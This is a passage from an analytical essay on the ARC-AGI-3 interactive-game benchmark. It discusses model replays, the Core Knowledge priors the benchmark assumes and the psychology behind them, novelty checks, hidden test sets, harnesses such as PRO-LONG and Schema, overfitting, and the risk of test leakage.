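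The principle from *Memento 3* explains the mistake. A win supports a theory only if the rival theories predicted a different result. If Opus's clicks would have won under either account of the rules, the win was no reason to prefer the teleporting account. To tell the two accounts apart, Opus needed to try an action for which they predicted different results, but after winning it had no obvious reason to look for one.

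Other researchers independently found the same problem. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that won the first level of wa30 with a theory of "pushable boxes" but failed the second with the same theory. At each new level, a player has to decide which of its conclusions hold throughout the environment and which applied only to the previous level.

People also struggle with ka59. In the foundation's controlled tests, three of the ten people who tried it completed all seven levels. Three completed none, and two completed only the first level, as Opus did. The results do not show whether those two also won with a wrong theory, but they do show that winning the first level is weak evidence of understanding for people too.

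The foundation also found that Opus tended to settle too soon on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 considered many theories and committed to none. In ar25, where the controls move objects in mirror image, Opus recognised the mirroring by step 4 and won the first level. GPT-5.5 also mentioned the mirroring, but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

The foundation disclosed in its notes that GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning during the official test, so the foundation ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to draw out fuller descriptions of how the model interpreted the environment and what it was considering. This weakens the comparison, because a model encouraged to describe its interpretations may well produce more of them, and some of GPT-5.5's indecision could come from the mode. The remark about Breakout is also tentative and does not by itself prove that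 the model acted on the idea.

In July 2026, OpenAI found a larger problem when it examined runs by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame contains 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 frames at most. The model could see its recent moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI attributed much of the confusion in the replays to these settings. Insofar as the same settings applied in May, a model that seemed unable to build on a discovery may have lost the reasoning that led to it.

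### GPT-6 Astra's notes and tools

The replays that ARC Prize published in September 2026 look very different. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played in the foundation's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It developed its own shorthand for them:

| Note | Environment | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓)` | s5i5 | The level and the current rotation of one part |
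| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | s5i5 | The cell to click for each operation |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | s5i5 | A plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, in order |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | wa30 | The turn, the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction |

This kind of compression was missing in May, when Opus noted what two controls did in cd82 but didn't connect them. In its notes on s5i5, Astra connects each control to an operation and each operation to a plan. Anthropic's Opus 5 was an intermediate step in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated environments into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. For a vertical mirror at column m, such an equation would place the image of an object at column x in column 2m − x. A player with this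 equation can predict every reflected move, even after the mirror shifts.

The foundation also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, the Duke University harness by Fox and colleagues, which keeps a complete log that the model can search with its own programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then a second for combat and a third for the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

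Between May and September, the models were replaced by newer ones, the harness changed how it handled memory, and in tu93 Astra had tools that the earlier models lacked. Fox and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which provides some evidence on how much the setup mattered. In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at the same time. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator of the environment without being asked to, and extended it when later levels introduced switches. It then searched the possible combinations of block positions and found routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, while a version that could run code but had no log averaged 34.2%.

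GPT-5.5 could therefore build a working model of at least one environment from its observations when it had a complete record and the means to analyse it. The May study described GPT-5.5's behaviour in a particular setup, and the model's failure to compress its observations there was not a fixed limit. Astra's result in tu93 should likewise be attributed to the model and its tools together. The people in the foundation's tests had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

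In May the foundation searched replays of 160 runs for failures, whereas in September it presented a few striking successes from a second set of replays. These successes show what Astra can do, but not how often it kept such precise notes or whether it kept them in the runs it lost.

### What a replay can prove

A replay reliably shows what a model did and when. If the model also made predictions, comparing them with the replay's frames can show that its world model is accurate. On level 7 of s5i5, Anthropic's Fable 5 fed the recorded actions into its simulator, compared the predicted frames with the real ones, and revised a rule that did not fit. Passing such a check shows that the rules are correct for the states the player has visited, but not that they hold elsewhere or that the player knows the goal.

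Written reasoning is harder to interpret because a model's explanation of an action may not be the real reason for it. Astra's notes in the Standard harness are better evidence than most explanations because the harness keeps none of the model's other thinking, so a plan can carry over to a later turn only if Astra wrote it down. Astra also solved nearly everything in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between actions. The foundation cannot read that reasoning, so Astra's most successful runs provide less evidence of how it reached its decisions.

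Success on later levels is stronger evidence of understanding than notes or a first win, because a wrong theory is less likely to work when mechanics are combined in new ways. A player who completes six or more levels in about as few actions as a person would must have a fairly accurate world model, at least of the parts that matter for winning.

But an accurate world model may not have been learned during play. The puzzle designer Guanghan Ning found an example in Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it cannot have learned them by playing. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games. Kamradt replied that the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated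 regression and did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

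## Core Knowledge: what players may be assumed to know

The ARC-AGI-3 environments are designed to require only Core Knowledge, the basic concepts that developmental psychologists attribute to all people from infancy, so that all players start with the same relevant knowledge. A player should need to know what an object is, for example, but not what a key looks like.

### The psychological theory

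Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, reject two older views of the mind. One is that people learn everything with a single general ability. The other is that evolution equipped them with a large collection of specialised tools. They argue instead that people have a few separate systems and build later knowledge on them. They describe four:

- **Objects.** Infants expect an object to hold together, to move along an unbroken path, and to affect other objects only by touching them.
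- **Agents.** Infants expect agents to pursue goals by efficient means. An agent does not need a face.
- **Number.** Infants can tell approximate quantities apart, and can roughly add and subtract them. At six months they need one quantity to be about twice the other, while adults can manage a ratio of 1.15 to 1.3.
- **Space.** Young children who have lost their bearings find their way by the shape of the room and often ignore landmarks such as a coloured wall.

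Spelke and Kinzler also suggested a fifth system, for recognising social partners. Spelke (2024) counts at least six systems in *Précis of What Babies Know*.

Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers often infer it from how long they look at things. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the block to reveal either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Infants who had seen the ends of the rod move together looked longer at the two pieces, as if they had expected a whole rod. Infants who had seen a still rod looked at both equally.

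A similar experiment tested infants' knowledge of agents. Three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier and make an object light up. When the researchers removed the barrier, they looked longer if the hand still took the detour, which suggests that the infants expected it to take the shorter route.

Evidence from other cultures matters most for ARC-AGI-3 because its designers assume that everyone has the core knowledge concepts. Spelke and Kinzler cite studies of the Munduruku, an Amazonian people who have no words for exact numbers beyond three but compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults.

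The systems also have limits. Infants can track only about three objects at a time. In one experiment, ten-month-olds saw a toy duck and a shoe appear in turn from behind a screen, but showed no sign of expecting two objects when the screen was removed.

### What psychologists dispute

In a commentary published with Spelke's article, Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler object that looking times reduce rich behaviour to a single number. Researchers sometimes interpret longer looking as interest in something new and sometimes as a preference for something familiar. The results also describe groups, not individual infants. A later eye-tracking study of the rod experiment found that the infants who reacted to the broken rod were those who had watched the rod's visible parts.

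Spelke replies that experiments on infants' reaching and research on newly hatched chicks and other young animals support the same conclusions about objects. Susan Carey, another commentator, accepts that the systems are innate but considers them part of perception, whereas Spelke places them between perception and thought. Some other commentators think Spelke treats too little as innate, and some think she treats too much as innate.

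For a test, it matters more that all players have the concepts than that the concepts are innate. Chollet and colleagues accordingly say that all humans share them and that children typically acquire them before the age of four. This standard is looser than Spelke's. By that age children have also learned much of a language and many local customs, so a designer who accepts anything a four-year-old knows could include a lot of cultural knowledge.

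### What the designers allow

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four kinds of permitted knowledge: objectness, basic geometry and topology, basic physics, and agentness (recognising that some objects pursue goals). The designers exclude numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

The list differs both from the psychological theory and from the one Chollet drew up for ARC-AGI-1:

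| | Spelke and Kinzler | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Cohesion, continuity, contact | Cohesion, persistence, contact | Coherent, persistent things that move, collide or hide one another |
| Agents | Goals and efficient means | Goals, helpful but perhaps not necessary | Objects that act with intent |
| Number | Approximate quantities | Counting, comparing, adding and subtracting, up to about 10 | Not on the list |
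| Geometry | Distances, angles and directions in the surroundings | Lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, inside and outside | Symmetry, rotation, inside and outside, connectedness, holes |
| Physics | Only the principles for objects | Only contact, such as a line that rebounds | Gravity, momentum, bouncing |

Knowledge of agents became more important when ARC moved to games. Chollet noted that ARC-AGI-1 had no concept of time, so a solver could, but did not have to, treat a grid as the result of someone's plan. In an environment such as tu93, which has guards and patrols, a player has to predict what other agents will do.

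*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) still included elementary integer arithmetic in Core Knowledge, but the ARC-AGI-3 list omits it. The ban on numbers presumably refers to written numerals, since players still deal with quantities. In ls20, for example, a player with a limited number of moves has to judge whether a route is short enough. Exact counting up to ten already went beyond the approximate system that Spelke and Kinzler describe, so the omission brings the list closer to infant knowledge in one respect. But it also makes the list incomplete by Chollet's own standard that a test should list all the knowledge it assumes.

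The physics category goes beyond the theory, since gravity, momentum and bouncing are not among Spelke and Kinzler's three principles for objects. Some environments violate those principles. In ls20, moving the block onto one object changes a symbol elsewhere on the screen, although infants expect objects to interact only by contact. Players can therefore use Core Knowledge concepts to describe an environment, but they may have to learn rules that contradict their expectations.

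Even the concept of an object can be ambiguous. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which examines how well AI systems understand the concepts in ARC puzzles, calls the necessary core knowledge "enormously open-ended". A player may need context to decide whether two touching shapes are one object or two.

### The argument for a fair comparison

Because nobody can fully measure what a player already knows, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with sufficiently similar prior knowledge. The case for limiting ARC-AGI-3 to Core Knowledge has three steps:

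1. If an environment requires only what all people know, people and machines that have this knowledge start on equal terms.
2. If it contains no language, facts or cultural symbols, a model gains no advantage from having trained on vast amounts of text.
3. Any difference in the number of actions therefore reflects how efficiently each player learns.

The weak point in the first step is the word "requires". A player may be able to win with Core Knowledge alone but win in fewer actions by knowing something else, and the score depends on the number of actions.

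The bias can raise or lower a machine's score. Machines are measured against people's action counts, so helpful habits that only people have make the test harder for machines. A model with helpful knowledge that people lack scores higher without having to learn anything during play.

### What people bring to a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on such knowledge. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions with a different appearance or different controls but the same underlying structure and shortest route. They recruited 120 new players online for each version. The players knew that they should use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but not what the goal was.

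| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Is the disrupted knowledge on the ARC-AGI-3 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | |
| Plain blocks in place of meaningful pictures | 4.3 | No, the designers exclude it |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | No, the designers exclude it |
| Plain blocks, with decoys that hide which ones matter | 7.7 | Yes, as objectness |
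| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | No |
| The same, with platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | No |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | No |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 | In part |
| Gravity that pulls sideways | About 3 | Yes, as basic physics |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 | No |

The results support part of the design. Almost everyone who played the original game took the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Removing pictures of familiar objects from ARC-AGI-3 therefore removes a large human advantage. People rely even more on distinct objects standing out, and the designers permit this knowledge.

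But people also lost time when the researchers disrupted knowledge that isn't on the list, such as the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. This assumption is useful in almost any ARC-AGI-3 environment, since a player who has bumped into one wall can avoid every other shape of the same colour.

Dubey and colleagues checked whether the changed versions were simply harder to see by giving simplified ones to a reinforcement learning system. It took about as long as before, except when similar things no longer looked alike, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. This was probably because its type of neural network is built to treat similar patterns as similar things.

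The official ARC-AGI-3 score magnifies such differences because it squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions. Minutes and actions are different measures, but suppose, as a rough illustration, that actions increased in proportion to minutes. A player unused to the controls would take about 1.7 times as many actions (3 ÷ 1.8) and score 36% on a level where others scored 100%. A player without any of the visual knowledge would take 11 times as many and score below 1%. A player who lacks the usual assumptions can therefore look like one who barely learns.

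The study is limited as evidence about ARC-AGI-3. It used one real-time game in which reflexes mattered, and many people gave up on the hardest version. It also did not compare regular gamers with other people, so it cannot show how much of the players' knowledge came from games rather than everyday life. Dubey and colleagues name some gaming expectations they did not test, such as that games have goals and that moving up or right usually means progress.

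### Core Knowledge or gaming habits?

One test of an environment feature is whether someone who had never seen a video game would need extra actions to understand it.

Mazes are probably the closest to Core Knowledge. A player needs to know that solid things block movement and that a path has to be continuous. Seeing the maze from above is more like reading a map, but Spelke and Kinzler cite evidence that core geometry helps people understand maps, even in remote cultures without formal schooling.

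Goals that involve matching a pattern rely only partly on core knowledge. Infants begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, according to research that Dubey and colleagues cite. But a player who recognises that two patterns differ won't know from that alone that the goal is to make them the same. In cd82, the picture in the corner shows what the player should produce. Someone who has done jigsaw puzzles or school worksheets will suspect this sooner than others.

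Understanding buttons and switches depends even more on experience. Infants expect one object to affect another by touching it, but a switch can open a door on the other side of the map. Adults know this from light switches, lifts and games, so it is common knowledge in some societies but not Core Knowledge.

Energy bars and lives are harder to defend as Core Knowledge. In ls20, anyone can see the bar get shorter with every move. A player who has used a phone or a car may guess that running out is bad, but one who hasn't may have to lose once to find out. Lives are a convention specific to games, and an infant has no reason to expect that an agent can fail three times and start again. The designers exclude green as a sign for "go", and an energy bar seems no less of a convention.

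Arrow keys are also a learned convention, and the results with reversed keys show that people rely on it. Models, which send numbered commands, do not get this help.

Players who expect levels to get harder have an advantage, because they look for the basic rules in the first level and expect additions later. Schoolwork also teaches this expectation. The foundation reduces this kind of advantage by telling both people and models that they are playing a game and should win. But the instruction is in words and assumes that the player knows what a game is, so it puts people and models on equal terms for one piece of cultural knowledge without removing the need for it.

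Most of these features are easy to learn, and none makes an environment impossible for a newcomer. The objection is that experienced players already know them or learn them with less effort. The foundation's way of choosing environments may reinforce this advantage. On its preview web page, *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation asked for game ideas that people could pick up in under a minute without instructions. When too few testers could solve an environment, the designers looked for unclear mechanics and revised them. Whether a mechanic seems clear depends on what the testers already know, so this process favours environments that match their habits.

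The human testers were members of the public whom the foundation did not select for special skills, but such a group can include many experienced gamers. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a collection of recordings of people thinking aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, reports that players draw on prior knowledge and recommends that future tests "challenge familiar priors". Comparing the action counts of gamers and non-gamers in the same environments would show more directly how much gaming experience helps.

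### Models without an infancy

Infants can learn about objects by watching them fall or disappear behind one another. A language model may learn similar concepts from text, pictures and other training data, but it may not be able to apply them to a grid of numbers. Chollet and colleagues designed the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 to expose solvers to all the Core Knowledge they would need. The public environments of ARC-AGI-3 are meant only to demonstrate the format, so a system has to learn the concepts elsewhere.

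*DiG-bench* offers some evidence that this matters. In its text versions of five environments, people did not show the efficiency advantage over the model that they have in the originals. This fits the idea that part of the human advantage comes from seeing objects in a picture, although the text versions also have different spatial logic.

*ARC-AGI-3* states that human reasoning, unlike that of models, is not bound by domain knowledge. Experiments by Dubey and colleagues make this contrast less sharp. When the researchers hid the usual visual clues, people explored almost at random, although their ability to reason had not changed.

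Models also have knowledge that the designers did not intend them to use. In the replays from spring 2026, models compared environments to Tetris, Sokoban and many other games. Removing words and pictures does not prevent this, because a model can recognise a game by how its pieces move. Blocks that slide when the player pushes them resemble Sokoban whatever they look like. The second step of the argument therefore holds for facts and symbols, but not for knowledge of game mechanics.

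People make similar mistakes. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### How far the designers' reply goes

The designers address the problem of human habits with an easy first level, which gives players a chance to learn the controls and counts least towards the score. A model therefore loses little if it needs a few extra actions to find out which command means "up". This works well for controls, which usually stay the same, but less well for habits of guessing goals, because new mechanics in later levels can give experienced players a further advantage.

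Chollet's more general defence is that every test assumes some knowledge, and a test of human-like intelligence should assume what humans know. This justifies using Core Knowledge as the common basis, but not treating gaming habits as part of it. Chollet warned in 2019 that hidden assumptions can favour either people or machines. He also acknowledged that the exact nature of innate human knowledge was an open question and that ARC might not capture it correctly.

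ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes general abstractions from literal analogies to remembered games. Knowing that objects can block one another helps a player, while treating an environment as Breakout wastes actions on the wrong ideas. On this view, the test is fair to a model that makes such a mistake, because intelligence includes choosing a suitable abstraction and dropping a bad one. People who know Breakout also have to notice when the comparison fails.

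This reply accounts only for wrong analogies. If a model remembers a game with the same mechanics, it can skip most of the exploration and get a high score without having to learn them. That possibility mattered little when models scored below 1%, but it matters much more now that a model has reached 100% under one test condition. Restricting environments to Core Knowledge cannot rule out such matches, because a game without cultural symbols can still be familiar.

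## Novelty, hidden test sets and special preparation

A game can rely only on Core Knowledge and still be familiar, so the foundation also requires every environment to be new. An environment can be new compared with existing video games, new compared with the other ARC-AGI-3 environments, or new to the system that plays it. *ARC-AGI-3* requires the first two kinds of novelty for an environment to be included. The third matters most for the score, but it depends on training data that the foundation cannot inspect.

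The comparison with existing video games relies on human judgement. Before anyone builds an environment, its developer writes a description of the idea and the team reviews it. The team can easily reject a copy of Tetris, but it can hardly exclude every familiar element. The public environments include a maze with guards, mirrored controls and shapes the player pushes, all of which exist in other games, so the novelty has to come from how an environment combines them.

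### The program-length test

The foundation compares two environments by the length of the programs that can win them. If one program could win both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solvers joined end to end, the environments are probably too alike. A joint program needs to contain any shared rules only once, so it saves more lines when the environments have more in common.

| Separate solvers | Joined end to end | One program for both | Saving | Result |
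|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 lines | 800 lines | 380 lines | 52.5% | Too alike |
| 400 and 400 lines | 800 lines | 600 lines | 25% | Different enough |
| 600 and 200 lines | 800 lines | 600 lines | 25% | Different enough |

In the bottom row, the 600-line solver for the larger environment also wins the smaller one without changes. The smaller environment adds nothing new, but the pair still passes.

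The threshold is lenient even for environments of equal size. A program that wins both environments also wins each one, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solver for either. If the shortest solver for each environment has 400 lines, the joint program needs at least 400 lines, which is exactly half of 800. The pair then fails only if a single 400-line program wins both environments. A joint program of 380 lines is possible only if the separate solvers were longer than necessary. If the two shortest solvers shared 350 of their 400 lines, the joint program would need about 450 lines, which is 44% fewer than 800, so the pair would pass.

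The result also depends on the programming language and on who writes the solvers. Suppose the solvers for two maze environments are 400 lines each, and 300 of those lines search for a route. A joint program includes the search only once, so it needs 500 lines instead of 800, a saving of 37.5%. In a language with a built-in route search, each solver shrinks to 100 lines and the joint program to 200. The saving disappears, although the environments have not changed. A programmer can also make any pair of environments look more alike by writing wordy separate solvers and a compact joint one.

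The test also depends on what counts as a solver. Because the environments are deterministic, a list of winning actions would be enough, and two such lists might have little in common even if the rules were identical. A general search program, however, might win many very different environments. *ARC-AGI-3* states the test in one sentence without settling these details, and offers it only as a practical check. That is probably enough for spotting near copies.

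The meaningless four-character codes also help keep an environment unfamiliar, but this protection weakens over time for the public environments. Papers and documentation now explain the rules of ls20 under that code, so a model trained on them might recall the rules if given the code.

### Three sets of environments

The foundation's main defence against prior exposure is to hide most of the environments.

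| Set | Environments | Who has access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Demonstrating the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation, which sends the frames to AI companies' servers during tests | Official scores for leading models |
| Fully private | 55 | The foundation and a few partners | The prize competition |

ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden environments for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes Lukas Donkers, one of the environments' developers, as saying that the private set is kept secret because AI companies could train on it if it leaked.

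The foundation chose clear, enjoyable environments for the public set because most people will encounter ARC-AGI-3 there. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the hidden environments are much harder for people and machines, use a wider range of mechanics and require players to combine them in more complex ways. The foundation deliberately made the hidden environments different in kind from the public ones (out-of-distribution), whereas in ARC-AGI-2 it had matched the two sets closely.

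Because of this change, public scores no longer predict hidden ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the semi-private one, according to ARC Prize's spring 2026 thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, list 13.3% and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The public score was 3.5 times the hidden one for Opus but only 1.7 times for Sol, so one can't be converted into the other at a fixed rate.

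The foundation has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. In the thread on Opus 4.8, it attributed the gap to the public set being easier by design. But in its current testing policy, which mentions GPT-6 Astra and so dates from September 2026 or later, it describes the public set as harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher. The policy does not explain the reversal, and the scores for Opus and Sol contradict the newer account. Under the same policy, the foundation rejects an outside submission's result if its public and semi-private scores differ by more than 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

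Much of this burden falls on outside researchers, because they generally cannot use the hidden environments. Nearly all published results for new agents therefore come from the 25 public ones. Teams in the prize competition receive a score on the hidden environments but little other information. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes an entry trained on all 25 public environments, whose developers say they cannot tell how the hidden ones differ.

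### Two kinds of overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways of preparing a system for the test. The first, task-specific overfitting, means preparing it for the same environments on which it will be scored. A developer can train a model on those environments, or study them and then write a harness suited to them.

The foundation itself released an extreme example, a program that replays recorded human games. The same actions always have the same results, so the replayed games win again. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the program scored 100% on the public set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what appears to be the same program, under the name "Human Intelligence Harness", at 95.3%. The program learns nothing during play, so a high public score by itself does not prove that a system can learn.

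Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes a less obvious case. An agent running on GPT-5.6 won every level of the public environments and produced manuals. Gemini 3.7 Flash learned from them and scored 96.42%. Bedi finds this more interesting than the perfect score because one model had learned from another. But using the manuals is task-specific preparation by the foundation's definition, since they gave Gemini knowledge that players are supposed to discover.

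Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 environments in general. A developer might train it on many lookalike environments, or build a harness with strategies for this type of game. Hidden environments expose a system that has only memorised the public ones, but they offer less protection against domain-specific preparation. The foundation had found the same weakness in the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

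### The Duke harness

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public environments, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

In this example, the harness's benefits carried over to new environments, but unreliably. The researchers had not worked with tr87 either, and the harness succeeded almost completely there. The example does not support a claim as strong as the one in *ARC-AGI-3*, which concludes that the performance of such harnesses on environments their designers have seen does not carry over to new ones.

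The same team later developed a version called PRO-LONG. Fox and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% with it across all 25 public environments, with at most 500 actions in each. This is weaker evidence of transfer than the original experiment, because the environments were public by then and the team could have studied all of them.

PRO-LONG contains very little that is specific to the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its prompt is only about 30 lines long, and each entry in its log contains the model's summarised plan, the action and the new grid. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% when it could also search the text, and 38.3% when it could analyse the log with Python. The method also helped in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, where scores were up to 2.2 times those of the same coding agent without the log.

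### The Schema harness

Schema asks more of the model. It organises play around a program that the model writes to describe the environment:

1. The model writes code that predicts the next frame from the current situation and an action.
2. The harness runs the code on all the actions so far and reports every wrong prediction.
3. The model uses the code to search for a winning plan, which costs no actions in the real environment.
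4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

In the third level of ls20, for example, the model's program did not include an object that changes the symbol's colour, so it predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but the symbol turned blue. In the check that followed, the program matched 138 of the 139 recorded transitions. After the model added the missing rule, the program matched all 139, and a search found a 15-step plan.

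The team announced Schema in July 2026 with a score of about 99% on the public set. Fox and colleagues point out that this result used two models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and counted the better of up to two attempts at each environment. In a September paper, Zeng and colleagues report 99.2% with Fable 5 alone. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. With Schema, it completed all 25 environments, including bp35.

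Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the harness to see which ones mattered. On the ten longest environments, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness, 58.8% when it had to describe the rules in prose, and 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped at failed predictions. In one level of ls20, the model wrongly predicted that it could refuel at the same station twice. Without the automatic stop, it continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction and ran out of energy.

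These results show that a harness can greatly improve how a model uses what it knows. The team could not test Schema on the hidden sets because it had no access to them, but Zeng and colleagues tested it on other benchmarks, which is a partial check on domain-specific overfitting. With GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games in *DiG-bench*, compared with 11 for a basic harness. The general approach therefore works beyond ARC-AGI-3, at least in other rule-discovery games.

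### The rule against custom harnesses

At launch, the foundation barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard, where it never reports public-set scores. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation said it wanted to measure the intelligence of the AI system without adding the human intelligence that went into designing a harness. It compared a system tested this way to a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time. In Chollet's terms, this tests "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has prepared for.

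Results with custom harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard. Anyone can submit a general-purpose, reproducible system, and by default the foundation does not verify the scores. Three entries from July 2026 scored at least 99% on the public set: Tycho for $2,986, Retrodict for $654 and baseline1 for $400. The foundation's own entry from May, adapted from the general agent OpenClaw with memory and code execution, scored 5.2%. Memory and code execution alone were evidently not enough for a high score, although the entries also used different models.

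Critics objected to the rule from the start. On 25 March 2026, the company Symbolica announced a score of 36% on the public set using its own harness. In a Hacker News discussion opened by lairv, *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the commenter krackers called the restriction arbitrary because using tools requires a harness and the foundation had not defined which ones were valid. Another commenter asked whether ordinary chatbots also count as harnesses, since they call tools while answering. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may use tools behind its provider's API, where the foundation cannot see them.

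The independent study *Can Claude Code cold-solve ARC-AGI-3?* generalizes the objection with the slogan "The model is not the agent." A language model only generates text, so it can act only through software that supplies its input and carries out the actions it outputs. On this view, every score belongs to a model together with a harness, and the official setup is just one harness, a very restrictive one.

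This is a good argument against describing the official test as free of harnesses, but it doesn't show that all harnesses should count equally. A harness that stores every frame would help an agent in many settings, while one that tells the model to look for a gauge and an exit would help mainly in games like ls20. Many harnesses fall in between. According to Fox and colleagues, one competing system has a prompt of around 600 lines that tells the model to build and maintain a simulator. This is far more guidance than PRO-LONG gives, but building a simulator is also a general technique. The foundation has relaxed its position somewhat. Since September 2026, it has also reported scores with a provider's own memory features.

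Another answer would be to allow any harness and use the hidden environments to identify the bad ones. The prize competition works roughly this way. Faisal reports that the first milestone prize went to The Duck, by Tufa Labs, in which a small open model writes and runs Python much as in the Duke harness. Hidden environments show whether such a system depends on the public ones, but they do not remove the advantage of strategies that people designed for ARC-AGI-3 as a whole. The result therefore measures how well a team can prepare a system for this kind of test.

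The foundation also expects good general ideas to move from harnesses into the models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, began as an outside technique and later became part of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. If the same happens with simulators and searchable logs, the rule will only delay their effect on official scores.

### Leaks through the testing process

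To test a commercial model, the foundation must send it the semi-private environments. Each frame passes through the company's servers, and a company that kept the records could later train on them. Between July and November 2026, ARC Prize added ARC-AGI-3 scores for models from eight companies to its *Results* page.

In its testing policy, ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It requires companies to agree not to retain the data, and it disables web search during tests because a model's queries could spread hidden material. It also plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

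A leaked record of a model's run would be more useful now than at launch. Models scored below 1% then, so their records would have shown little beyond the early levels. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly every level under one test condition, so records of such a run contain winning actions for almost the whole test. A model that memorised those actions could repeat them, as the program that replays human games does.

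Leaks are a documented problem for other tests. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed.

The foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores to detect leaks. If the gap narrows over time, models may have been exposed to the hidden set. This check becomes useless once a model approaches 100% on both sets, because the gap then closes whether or not anything has leaked. It is also hard to interpret while the foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set should produce the higher score.

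Anthropic's data retention requirement for Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, conflicted with the foundation's rule. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model for this reason. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

It could still use the public environments. Models of the Fable class scored about 20% on these in July, according to the list by Zeng and colleagues. The *Results* page now lists Fable 5's scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but not on ARC-AGI-3. The first Fable model with an ARC-AGI-3 score there is Fable 5.2, which scored 97.72% in November. Protecting the hidden set therefore left the official results without one of the summer's strongest models.

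### Training on lookalike environments

Data agreements don't stop a company from making its own practice material. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark that measures learning over a series of games, shows how far AI can automate this work. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 used the foundation's engine to write 28 new games designed to differ from the public environments. Each game had its own mechanics, a first level, a generator and a solver.

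The researchers kept 25 of the games. Moonshot AI's model Kimi solved 28% of their levels, the same share as in the public ARC-AGI-3 environments. When the researchers ran Kimi through Moonshot's own service, it solved 27% of the levels in these games and 33% in the public environments. No person has played the games, so nobody knows whether people would find them easy, as the foundation's standard requires. Several are versions of well-known puzzles. But practice material does not have to meet the standards of a good test, and a company could produce far more of it.

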